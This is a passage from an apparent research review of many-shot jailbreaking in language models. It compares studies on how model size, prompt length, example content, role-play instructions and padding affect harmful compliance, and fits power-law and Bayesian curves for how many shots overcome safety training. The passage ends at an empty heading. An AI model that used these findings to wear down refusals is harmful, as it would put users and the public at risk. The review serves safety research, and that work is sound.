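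Some evidence suggests that larger models need more training before their behaviour changes. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned toy models on one of the five kinds of artificial sequence they had learned, then estimated each model's prior for every kind. The prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured kind once fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher in larger models. The models' knowledge of the different kinds of sequence, however, changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning at every size. If safety training works in the same way, an amount that is enough for a small model may leave a large one with a higher prior for the unwanted behaviour. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest toy model had 114 million parameters, about a seventieth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

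By contrast, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of resistance to attack. They attacked models by adding short strings of text, many of them chosen by an optimisation procedure, and then trained the models on the successful attacks. Training the larger models still took more computation because they use more to process each example.

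Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. When models classified film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against one with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Resistance rose consistently with size only in the safety-trained versions of Qwen 2.5, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues attribute this to larger models learning more from each safety example. Even before any attack, the smallest of these models refused only 56 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 98 per cent for the largest.

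The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues trained only on the favoured behaviour, while Howe and colleagues trained on the specific inputs that had made the models fail. Arora and colleagues also measured many-shot jailbreaking on post-trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but mainly to compare how well different curves fit the results, rather than to test whether larger models are easier to jailbreak.

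### Learning faster and being less safe

Even if a larger model learns any pattern faster, it isn't necessarily less safe when deployed. Faster learning means a steeper slope, but how often the model gives harmful answers to prompts that people can actually send also depends on the starting point.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) studied a different kind of jailbreak. It tested models of many sizes on harmful requests, first asked plainly and then wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which separates the models' compliance without the attack from the effect of the attack.

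| Model | Harmful-response rate, plain | Harmful-response rate, wrapped | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.79 |

The 70B model is by far the safest of the three, but mostly because its rate of harmful compliance was lower before the jailbreak. The jailbreak added roughly 2 to 3 to the log-odds of harmful compliance in models of every size. The slightly smaller rise in large models is weak evidence of extra resistance, because their rates without the jailbreak are so low that a few errors by the judge can distort them.

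Llama 3.1 70B is therefore the safest Llama model in this study but the least safe in Kim and colleagues' many-shot tests. How the sizes rank in safety depends on the attack as well as the model family. Susceptibility also doesn't always rise or fall steadily with size. In *JailBound* (2026), which used another general jailbreaking method, attack success peaked at 14 billion parameters for Qwen 2.5, 9 billion for Qwen 3.5 and 12 billion for Google's Gemma.

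The invented "steeper slope" models from earlier show how a lower starting rate could offset faster learning. Both models start with a 1 in 3,000 probability of giving a one-word harmful answer. That probability reaches one half, an NLL of 0.69, after about 450 shots for the smaller model and about 130 for the larger one. If better safety training cut the larger model's starting probability to about 1 in 2.5 million, it would also need about 450 shots. It would then be the safer model at shorter prompts and the more dangerous one at longer prompts, which are possible only if its context window holds more than 450 shots.

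## Experiments that vary the content: do the examples matter, or only the length?

In most of the experiments so far, each extra example also made the prompt longer. The rise in harmful answers could therefore come from what the examples show, or from a general weakness of safety training in long prompts. Kim and colleagues varied content and length separately on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, and concluded that length was the main cause. If they are right, models do not treat the examples as evidence of how to behave, and theories that assume they do are wrong about why harmful answers increase.

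### Same length, different numbers of examples

Kim and colleagues assembled three sets of harmful examples, each large enough to fill a context window of about 128,000 tokens. One had 128 examples of about 1,000 tokens each, another had 512 of about 250, and the third had 2,048 of about 60. Prompts of the same length could therefore contain very different numbers of examples. The prompts also included the role-play instruction mentioned earlier. The table gives the harmful-response rates for Llama 3.1 70B, with the number of examples in brackets.

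| Prompt length in tokens | Long examples | Medium examples | Short examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% (1) | 34% (4) | 73% (16) |
| 4,000 | 8% (4) | 0% (16) | 46% (64) |
| 8,000 | 6% (8) | 2% (32) | 68% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2% (32) | 4% (128) | 23% (512) |
| 128,000 | 88% (128) | 85% (512) | 80% (2,048) |

With a full context window, the rate was between 80 and 88 per cent, although the number of examples varied sixteenfold. With long and medium-length examples, the rate started high, fell almost to zero as the window filled, and jumped at the end. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models and argued that ordinary in-context learning could not produce it, because more examples normally improve performance.

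Length alone doesn't explain the middle rows either. At 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 68 per cent of requests after 128 short examples, but with only 2 to 6 per cent after fewer, longer ones. At that length, either the number of examples mattered or some other feature of the short examples did, such as their brief answers.

### Same length, different content

Kim and colleagues also filled the window with other material: ordinary questions with harmless answers, an equal mixture of harmful and harmless examples, published essays, and meaningless placeholder text. The rates below are for full windows, again with the role-play instruction.

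| Content of the prompt | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 87% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 50% | 68% |
| Harmless examples | 71% | 33% |
| Essays | 68% | 15% |
| Placeholder text | 18% | 95% |

In shorter prompts, harmless examples often led to more harmful answers than harmful examples did. After eight harmless examples, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 90 per cent of the requests, compared with 4 per cent after eight harmful ones. For the 8B model, the rates were 22 per cent and zero. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples led to more compliance in Llama models at every length, but in their own figures for the 70B model, compliance rose with the share of harmful examples when the context window was full.

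The content of the examples clearly matters in a full context window, but its harmfulness is only part of the reason. If only length mattered, the five rates for each model in the table would be roughly equal, but they run from 18 to 87 per cent for the Qwen model and from 15 to 95 per cent for the Llama model. The order also differs between the models, with placeholder text having the lowest rate in one and the highest in the other.

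### What the role-play instruction changes

An instruction that pushes a model towards compliance makes all these results hard to interpret. Before seeing any examples, Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 36 per cent of requests with the role-play instruction and none with the ordinary one. A single harmful example raised Llama 3.1 70B's compliance from 3 to 47 per cent with the role-play instruction, but left it at zero with the ordinary one.

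With the ordinary instruction, the early peak and the decline disappear, and only the late rise described in the previous section remains. The decline is therefore poor evidence that harmful examples lose their effect as they accumulate. The role-play instruction may be losing its effect instead, because it comes at the start of the prompt and every added example moves it further from the final question. But distance can't be the whole explanation. When Kim and colleagues used essays instead of examples, the rate in most models peaked at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens rather than at 500 to 1,000, so the number of exchanges also seems to affect when the decline begins.

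Kim and colleagues tested harmless examples only with the role-play instruction. Their finding that harmless examples work as well as harmful ones may therefore not apply to prompts without that instruction, like those Anil and colleagues used.

Kim and colleagues relied on harmful-response rates because, as they point out, the NLL of a text tends to fall in longer contexts whatever the text is. That is a fair objection to using NLL alone. But relying on rates alone limits their challenge, because rates can miss a gradual effect of the examples, as may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B.

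Kim and colleagues also took their harmful examples from public datasets, which developers may have used in safety training, so a model might recognise the examples as material to refuse. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain why they found no consistent benefit from varied topics, whereas Anil and colleagues, who had a model write new examples, did find one.

### Instruction tuning reversed the pattern

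One comparison by Kim and colleagues supports the evidence account. The base model of Llama 3.1 8B gave more harmful answers after harmful examples than after harmless ones, as one would expect if it were continuing the pattern in the prompt. The order was reversed in the instruction-tuned version, where harmful examples had less effect than in the base model and harmless examples had more.

Meta's training offers a likely reason. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta fine-tuned its models on conversations in which the assistant behaves safely after a series of unsafe examples, and that this neutralised prompts with up to 256 shots. For a model trained this way, a run of harmful examples may be a cue to refuse, which harmless examples don't provide. The content of the examples would still matter a great deal, but training would have changed how it affects the model.

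This explanation is untested, but it predicts that the reversal should be weaker in models without such training, and the Qwen results are compatible with that. Neither harmful nor harmless examples consistently produced more harmful answers in Qwen 2.5 14B, but when the examples filled the context window, the harmful ones produced more in both the 7B and the 14B model.

### Does length weaken refusal by itself?

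Long prompts with no examples of compliance test the effect of length more cleanly. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents tasks that required several steps and simulated tools, then padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of random text.

The effect of padding on refusals varied between agents. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and about 40 per cent with the longest padding. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80 per cent and refused less as the padding grew, though the paper's abstract puts its final rate at about 10 per cent while the main text says the rate halved. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high, and DeepSeek-V3.1's dipped slightly before jumping near the end of its context window.

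The agents also became worse at harmless tasks, so fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more successful harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score on the harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Longer contexts seem to make behaviour erratic in general, including refusal.

Hadeliya and colleagues also found that padding did more damage when it came after the task description, separating the description from the point where the agent had to act. This fits the idea that the role-play instruction lost influence as examples pushed it further back.

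Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, studied requests about real documents, which averaged 5,424 words. Llama 3.1 8B answered safely in 74 per cent of cases when given only the request, but in 13 per cent when also given the document. The scoring exaggerates that gap because the researchers tested each request with a document twice, once placing the request before the document and once after, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe.

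To separate content from length, Lu and colleagues gave four models either a relevant document, an unrelated document or random words, all of the same length. Every model was least safe with the relevant document, and the other two conditions gave results similar to each other. Relevant documents are not examples of an assistant complying, so content can evidently weaken refusal without demonstrating compliance. The relevant document may supply material for the answer or make the request look more legitimate.

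A further test used contexts of different lengths, built by adding paragraphs from each document in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. The safety of GPT-4o dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew, even though each addition was less relevant than the text before it. This is good evidence that length affects the safety of the Llama models, but little evidence that it affects GPT-4o's.

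### Examples as evidence in short prompts

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* tests the evidence account with small numbers of examples, 12 at most. The researchers varied the number of harmful examples in some tests. In others, they kept the total at eight and varied how many were harmful. Their harmless examples are meant to reinforce safe behaviour, for instance by showing a refusal, whereas those of Kim and colleagues show an assistant answering ordinary questions. The rates below are for three of the seven models, from the version of the test in which only the text was adversarial.

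| Examples in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 19% | 21% |
| 2 harmful, 6 harmless | 12% | 17% | 26% |
| 4 harmful, 4 harmless | 29% | 30% | 39% |
| 4 harmful | 29% | 38% | 44% |
| 8 harmful | 36% | 40% | 53% |

The two rows with four harmful examples are the most informative. Adding four harmless examples lowered the rate of harmful behaviour in all 21 comparisons, which cover seven models and three versions of the test, by between 0.6 and 11 percentage points. If only length mattered, the longer prompt would have left the rate unchanged or raised it. Some of these falls are too small to mean much individually, but their consistency suggests that harmless examples make the harmful behaviour less likely.

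Harmless examples seem to have a smaller effect than harmful ones. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the first four harmful examples raised the log-odds of a harmful answer by about 1.0, and the four harmless examples lowered them by about 0.2.

The researchers also fitted a logistic curve to some of their measurements and used it to predict the rest, with an average error of about 3 percentage points. This confirms that the rates vary smoothly with the number, share, strength and variety of the harmful examples, but it supports the underlying theory less strongly, because many theories would predict a smooth rise.

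The study has two limits. Both the examples and the final questions contained adversarial alterations, which is why the models complied with 11 to 37 per cent of the text requests without any examples. The study also used at most 12 examples, so its results can't show what happens at 100,000 tokens.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* found a similar effect in many-shot prompts. Adding one example of safe behaviour at the end substantially lowered the harmful-response rate, even though it made the prompt slightly longer. Part of the effect may come from the example's position immediately before the answer.

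### Separating the two explanations

Some results make sense only if models use the content of the examples. Claude 2.0 began insulting users after about eight shots, in a prompt too short for any long-context weakness to matter. Extra length also cannot explain how the models tested by Bigelow and colleagues learned which answers fitted a personality trait, or why the share of harmful examples has an effect in short prompts.

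The late rise in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B is too abrupt for gradual learning, and in Llama 3.1 70B it also appeared with placeholder text, which demonstrates no harmful behaviour. Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window is many times longer than 128,000 tokens, showed no such jump, with rates of 32, 21 and 31 per cent at 128, 256 and 512 harmful examples. How much of the context window a prompt fills may therefore matter more than its absolute length, although the smaller Llama models have the same window as the 70B model and showed no late rise.

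Both effects can occur in the same model, and an experiment could measure each by varying the number of examples and the total length independently. The table shows the results expected if only one effect is present.

| Prompt | Harmful answers if examples are evidence | Harmful answers if length weakens refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 32 harmful examples | Starting level | Starting level |
| The same 32 plus neutral text, four times as long | About the same | More |
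| 128 harmful examples, four times as long | More | As many as with neutral text |
| 32 harmful examples and 96 refusals, four times as long | Fewer | As many as with neutral text |

Harmless questions with helpful answers would be a useful fifth condition, but the evidence account makes no clear prediction for them because they could suggest either that the assistant is behaving normally or that it answers whatever it is asked. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) addresses this question by varying the mix of harmless and harmful compliance in the prompt.

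The experiment would need an ordinary instruction and newly written examples, and it should test both base and post-trained models. It should also measure the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of both the harmful answer and a fixed refusal. If both NLLs fell equally as the prompt grew, that would mean only that the model predicts text in general better after a longer prompt. Length could be ruled out as the cause if only the harmful answer became more likely, and only when the added text contained harmful examples.

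## Mathematical accounts of the curve

Several teams have tried to derive the curve from simple assumptions about how a model uses its examples. In all of these accounts, harmful answers can become more likely as examples accumulate, so a rising curve is not evidence for one over another. The accounts differ in how fast the evidence from the examples builds up, which determines how many more examples a prompt needs once safety training has made the harmful behaviour less likely.

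### An attention head that takes an average

Anil and colleagues offer a toy model built around an attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Early layers condense each shot into a vector, or list of numbers, at its last token. A single attention head then averages these vectors with equal weight. The remaining layers use this average and the final question to produce an answer.

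If the shots yield vectors v₁ to vₙ, the head outputs

hₙ = (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

Let v be the average over all possible shots. The output hₙ scatters around v, and its variance is the variance of one shot, σ², divided by n. Now let f(h) be the probability of a harmful answer when the head outputs h. Near v, a Taylor expansion approximates f by its value at v, a term for its slope and a term for its curvature. If each vector is a single number, this is

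f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)(hₙ − v) + ½f″(v)(hₙ − v)²

The last step is to average over random choices of shots. The slope term disappears, because deviations above and below v cancel. The squared deviation averages to σ²/n, which leaves

average of f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f″(v)σ²/(2n)

The probability therefore approaches its limit as 1/n. (Anil and colleagues drop the factor of ½, which does not affect the exponent.) If the limit is 0.9 and f″(v)σ² is −0.8, the probability is 0.8 after 4 shots, 0.875 after 16 and 0.894 after 64, so each quadrupling of the shots reduces the distance from the limit to a quarter of what it was. The NLL approaches its floor at the same rate, provided the limiting probability is not zero.

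The toy model derives a power law from plausible assumptions, but it fixes the slope α at 1. The slopes that Anil and colleagues fitted vary, and in the Claude 2.0 family they grew with model size. A floor can distort a slope read from a graph, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks, but nothing in the toy model would make a larger model learn faster.

The model also has no term for a prior. A single shot already gives the head the right output on average, and further shots only reduce the noise. Whether less noise makes harmful answers more likely depends on the sign of the curvature f″(v), which the model does not specify.

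Anil and colleagues describe a second mechanism that more closely resembles a prior. Attention heads usually give some weight to the token that marks the start of the text. If this token gets *w* times as much attention as one shot, its share of the total after *n* shots is w/(n + w). For w = 4, that share is 50 per cent after 4 shots, 20 per cent after 16 and 6 per cent after 64. The start token then acts like a default that counts for four shots, and its influence also fades as 1/n. The team left testing both mechanisms to later work.

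### Curves that stay finite at zero shots

A pure power law has an awkward feature: at zero shots the NLL is infinite. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a bounded power law,

NLL = C × (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

where n_c sets roughly how many shots it takes before the curve turns downwards. At zero shots the NLL is C + K. When n is far below n_c the curve is nearly flat, and when n is far above it the curve becomes an ordinary power law. It described the psychopathy results for models of several sizes well, even with few shots. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the extra adjustable constant may be the reason.

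Arora and colleagues point out that a much older curve also levels off at both ends. It is the logistic function, applied to the logarithm of the number of shots:

NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^α) + K

The two formulas differ only in whether the exponent applies to the whole bracket or just to n/n_c, and they are identical when α is 1. Arora and colleagues argue that the toy attention model must miss the real mechanism, because it predicts a curve with one level end, and curves with two fit real models better. This objection holds for the averaging of noisy shots. It is weaker for the start token, because the token's share, w/(n + w), equals 1/(1 + n/w), which is the bounded power law with α = 1 and n_c = w.

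### Bayes' theorem, once per example

Arora and colleagues start from an ideal learner instead of a network. The learner assigns a prior to each of several possible tasks and updates by Bayes' theorem after every example. Two tasks, the demonstrated behaviour and its alternative, are enough to show the main idea. Let their priors be ρ₁ and ρ₂, and let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of an example of the demonstrated kind under each task.

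Each example multiplies the weight of the demonstrated behaviour by P₁ and the weight of the alternative by P₂. After n examples the weights are ρ₁P₁^n and ρ₂P₂^n. The learner then predicts the next answer by averaging the two behaviours according to their weights:

probability = (ρ₁P₁^(n+1) + ρ₂P₂^(n+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^n + ρ₂P₂^n)

Dividing one weight by the other and taking logarithms gives

log-odds = log(ρ₁/ρ₂) + n × log(P₁/P₂)

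so every example adds the same amount, as every late bus did for the commuter. The derivation assumes that all the examples are equally informative. Real examples vary in length and content, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by an efficiency coefficient that they estimate from the data. A coefficient of 0.1 means that ten real examples count as one ideal example. It stretches the curve sideways, but the log-odds still rise in a straight line.

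The table shows a learner with a prior of 1 per cent, P₁ = 0.8 and P₂ = 0.2.

| Examples | Log-odds | Weight of demonstrated behaviour | Probability of the answer | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | 21% | 1.580 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 14% | 28% | 1.261 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 72% | 63% | 0.458 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 98% | 79% | 0.241 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 99.8% | 80% | 0.224 |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve. Even a learner that is certain of the demonstrated behaviour gives this particular answer a probability of only 0.8, so the NLL cannot fall below 0.223.

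However, a learner that gets constant evidence from each example learns too quickly at the end to follow a power law. Between 6 and 8 examples, the gap between the NLL and its floor shrinks by a factor of about 16, and every further pair of examples would shrink it by the same factor, which is exponential decay. Under a power law, the number of examples has to double each time to shrink the gap by a constant factor.

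*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* derives the same straight line from a harmful and a safe "mode", then subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar examples because they are partly redundant. The penalty slows the growth in a short prompt but becomes too large in a long one, since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of examples. If each example adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.01, the 101st example has no net effect and every later one makes harmful answers less likely. The penalty per pair would have to shrink as the prompt gets longer for the formula to describe hundreds of shots.

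The same study offers some evidence for using exactly two modes. It sorted the internal states of Qwen3-VL 8B under various prompts into one to four clusters, and two clusters gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. But prompts with and without harmful examples might well produce two clusters even in a model that did not weigh evidence.

The constant evidence per example comes from having a few sharply defined behaviours, not from Bayes' theorem itself. Laplace's rule of succession shows this. Suppose a Bayesian learner knows only that each answer is harmful with some fixed probability, and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After n harmful answers in a row, it assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the next answer being harmful. The log-odds are log(n + 1), so each example adds less than the one before, and the NLL falls roughly as 1/n, which is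 a power law.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

Bigelow and colleagues keep two behaviours but let each example add less than the one before. If the nth example adds A × n^(−α), then N examples add approximately

A × N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

With A = 1 and α = 0.5, a hundred examples are worth about 20, instead of the 100 they would be worth at a constant rate. Writing γ for A/(1 − α) and b for the prior log-odds gives the belief model:

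log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The crossover point is where this equals zero:

N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

When the constant α is zero, each example adds the same amount and the model reduces to the straight line of Arora and colleagues. As α approaches 1, the total comes to resemble 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows as the logarithm of N.

The discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), a study of how models learn during training. The paper derives it by assuming that training loss falls as a power law, then calculating how many updates an ideal Bayesian learner would have needed for the same improvement. Bigelow and colleagues apply the discount to examples in a prompt. They assume the slowdown because earlier experiments found it, so their model describes it compactly but doesn't explain where it comes from.

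The belief model's derivation starts from a power law for the NLL, but the resulting curve does not follow one. Once the demonstrated behaviour is much more likely than not, the NLL of a one-word answer is close to e^(−log-odds), which in this model falls as e^(−γN^(1−α)). This is eventually faster than any power law. The difference may be too small to notice with at most 128 examples, but it would matter to anyone extending the curve to thousands.

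### Power laws that come from averaging

Perhaps no single request follows a power law. Every NLL curve in this field averages over many final questions, and an average can have a different shape from the curves for the individual questions.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed this for a different procedure, in which a model makes many independent attempts at each problem and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the negative logarithm of the success rate on each problem should fall exponentially with k. Other researchers had found that the same quantity falls as a power law when they average the success rate over a set of problems.

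Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both patterns in the same data, which covered 128 mathematical problems and 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The two patterns are compatible because a few problems have such a small p that they remain unsolved after the rest have been solved, and these few determine the end of the average curve. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The results for Llama 3 8B supported the theory. Every request succeeded within the available attempts, so the model had no group of nearly unbreakable requests, and its average changed faster than any power law.

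Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that repeated sampling follows a clean power law and finds an exponent that drifts as the attempts increase.

The same mathematics applies to the number of shots, n. Suppose the removable part of the NLL for each final question falls as e^(−rn), where the rate r differs between questions. If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over questions is (1 − e^(−n))/n, which quickly approaches 1/n.

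| Shots | Every question at rate 0.5 | Rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.063 |
| 64 | 0.00000000000001 | 0.016 |

More slow questions give a shallower slope, so this account, unlike the toy attention model, allows α to vary. The slope would then measure how much the questions differ as well as how fast the model learns.

Other fields use the same argument. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) applies it to the number of layers in a network, where features that each converge exponentially can add up to a power law. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a learner has to master many situations, and the share not yet mastered falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, but as a power law if their frequencies have a long tail of rare cases. *Learning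 Curve Theory* (2021) found that many, but not all, data distributions lead to power laws in a simple model of learning. Because power laws arise so easily, finding one is only weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

No published work seems to have tested the averaging account for shots. The closest thing is a remark by Bigelow and colleagues that their model fits averages of a language model's behaviour better than the raw data. This is compatible with averaging, but noise in the raw data would have the same effect. A proper test would fit a curve to each final question separately. If averaging is the whole explanation, the log-odds for a single question should rise in a straight line, with no discount.

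### How much protection a lower prior buys

The accounts differ most usefully in how the log-odds of the harmful behaviour grow:

- In proportion to N, if each example adds constant evidence
- In proportion to N^(1−α), in the belief model
- Eventually in proportion to log N, if the NLL of a one-word answer follows a pure power law

An answer's probability is e^(−NLL), where NLL is its negative log-likelihood, so its log-odds are −log(e^(NLL) − 1). When the NLL is small, the log-odds are close to −log(NLL), which equals α log n − log C if the NLL is C × n^(−α).

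Suppose a model's prior log-odds for a harmful behaviour are −6, a probability of about 1 in 400, and its crossover point is at 55 shots. Safety training lowers the prior to −9, or about 1 in 8,000, and changes nothing else. We discuss in the next section whether real training changes only the prior. How many shots does the prompt now need to reach the crossover point?

If every shot adds the same evidence, each adds 6/55 = 0.109, and covering a distance of 9 takes 9/0.109, or about 83 shots. With square-root growth, which is the belief model with α = 0.5, covering 1.5 times the distance takes 1.5² times as many shots, or 124. With logarithmic growth, the prior is counted from the first shot because log 0 is undefined. The logarithm of the number of shots must then be 1.5 times as great, which gives 55^1.5, or 408 shots. The table adds a further step of training, to −12.

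| Growth of log-odds | Crossover, prior −6 | Crossover, prior −9 | Crossover, prior −12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to N | 55 | 83 | 110 |
| Proportional to √N | 55 | 124 | 220 |
| Proportional to log N | 55 | 408 | 3,025 |

The same training adds 28 shots in one case and 353 in another. The gap is wider still over a modern context window. A million tokens hold about 2,900 shots of the length that Anil and colleagues used for policy-breaking requests. To keep the crossover point beyond 2,900 shots, the prior would have to be about 1 in 150,000 if evidence grows logarithmically, which sounds achievable. It would have to be about 1 in 10^19 if evidence grows with the square root of the number of shots, and about 1 in 10^137 if every shot adds the same amount of evidence.

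Under a pure power law, the log-odds grow logarithmically only once the NLL is small, which it is not before the crossover, so the logarithmic row does not show what a pure power law predicts. An exact power law that starts at log-odds of −6 and crosses at 55 shots has a slope of 0.54. Lowering the starting log-odds to −9 with the same slope moves the crossover to about 117 shots, close to the square-root result.

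Anil and colleagues write that the number of shots needed grows exponentially with the intercept. This is true if the intercept is the height of the line on a logarithmic axis, where each one-unit increase multiplies C by a constant. If C itself rises in equal steps, as when the prior log-odds go from −6 to −9 to −12, the number of shots grows only as a power of C.

### Comparing the fits

Arora and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of curves. They trained toy models on artificial sequences from five random processes, so they knew the true priors. The table gives each curve's typical error as a fraction of the average probability. For "Prediction", the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5 per cent of the points and tested it on the remaining 95 per cent.

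| Curve | Toy models, fit to all points | Toy models, prediction | Seven real models, fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law fits the toy data marginally worse than its rivals but makes the best predictions. It still predicted best when the researchers trained models of all sizes for the same number of steps instead of using equal amounts of computation. Its error was then 0.047, compared with 0.073 for the power law. The fitted priors were also roughly equal for the five processes, which was correct.

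This success depends on limiting the number of adjustable constants, which the version in the table does by setting many of the probabilities equal to one another. Without that restriction, the law had one of the best fits to the full data but by far the worst error, 0.182, when predicting points beyond those used to fit it.

The toy test gives the Bayesian law one advantage, because its data came from a small set of distinct processes, as the law assumes. Nobody knows whether the behaviours inside a real language model are as distinct.

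On the seven real models, most of the differences were not statistically significant, but the logistic curve's error was slightly lower than the Bayesian law's, and that difference was significant. The errors are also measured in probability rather than NLL, so mistakes about rare answers barely affect them. If a curve predicts 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in a million, the error is only about 0.0001, even though the prediction is 100 times too high. These low probabilities matter most to someone who wants early warning of a jailbreak.

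Bigelow and colleagues tested the belief model by changing the prior with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a language model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a trait. In the belief model, steering adds a constant to the log-odds. They fitted the belief model at some steering strengths and used it to predict behaviour at others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five personality traits, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were similar, except that the correlation for crossover points in Qwen was lower, at 0.91.

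The correlation was also 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which picked up the traits after only a few examples. It was 0.96 for a task that required learning scrambled labels for financial news, and 0.87 for traits that the models already tended to show. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards chance.

These results are good evidence that shifting the prior shifts the crossover point in a predictable way. They are weaker evidence about the form of the growth, because the held-out data differed from the fitted data in steering strength but covered the same prompt lengths. A high correlation is also easy to achieve when all the candidate curves are S-shaped. The square-root and logarithmic curves in the 55-shot example have a correlation of 0.98 with each other over the non-zero prompt lengths that Bigelow and colleagues used,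 but they differ by a factor of three in the effect they predict for training.

Claude 2.0's harmful-response rates for deception distinguish the forms better. Each form in the table below passes through the observed rates at 16 shots (6 per cent) and 205 shots (73 per cent), so the forms can be compared by how well they predict the rates in between.

| Shots | Observed | Proportional to N | Proportional to √N | Proportional to log N |
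|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18% | 8% | 10% | 15% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 21% | 32% |
| 128 | 51% | 37% | 47% | 57% |

Constant evidence per example clearly fails to fit the data, and the logarithm fits best. A square-root curve fits poorly even if we don't require it to pass through the two end points. Its best fit to the rates from 16 shots upwards implies a rate of about 8.5 per cent at 8 shots, where Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers about 1 per cent of the time. The belief model could still match the data with an α close to 1.

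A lower prior gives the most protection if evidence grows logarithmically with the number of shots, but the measured rates don't establish that it does, because they are averages over many requests. Suppose each request has its own crossover point, some at 10 shots and some at 500, and the model switches quite sharply from refusing to complying at that point. The overall rate is then the share of requests whose crossover point the prompt has passed. If the crossover points are spread widely on a logarithmic scale, that share rises slowly with log N, even if the evidence for each request grows linearly with N. Lowering the prior from −6 to −9 would then multiply every crossover point by 1.5, so the prompt that needed 55 shots would need 83, not the 408 it would need under logarithmic growth. Separate curves for individual requests would show whether the evidence grows linearly or logarithmically.

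## Experiments on what safety training changes: the prior or the knowledge

The crossover figures above depend on the assumption that safety training lowers a model's prior for harmful behaviour and changes nothing else. Training might also damage the model's knowledge of the behaviour, meaning its ability to produce that behaviour after adopting it. Researchers have mostly tested this by inferring the answer from the shape of the curve, though a few experiments measure the model's internal activity.

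The Bayesian learner described earlier shows how the two changes would differ. It had a prior of 1 per cent and answer probabilities of 0.8 under the demonstrated behaviour and 0.2 under the alternative. Suppose one kind of training cuts the prior to 1 in 10,000, while another leaves the prior alone but halves the 0.8 to 0.4. The table gives the probability of the demonstrated answer.

| Examples | Before training | Prior lowered | Knowledge reduced |
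|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 63% | 21% | 23% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% | 34% |
| 12 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 16 | 80% | 80% | 40% |

A lower prior delays the rise but leaves the ceiling at 80 per cent. Reduced knowledge halves the ceiling and also slows the rise, because each example now fits the demonstrated behaviour only twice as well as the alternative, instead of four times as well. The two trained learners look almost the same after four examples, so an experiment has to continue until the curve levels off in order to distinguish them.

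### Toy models with known sources

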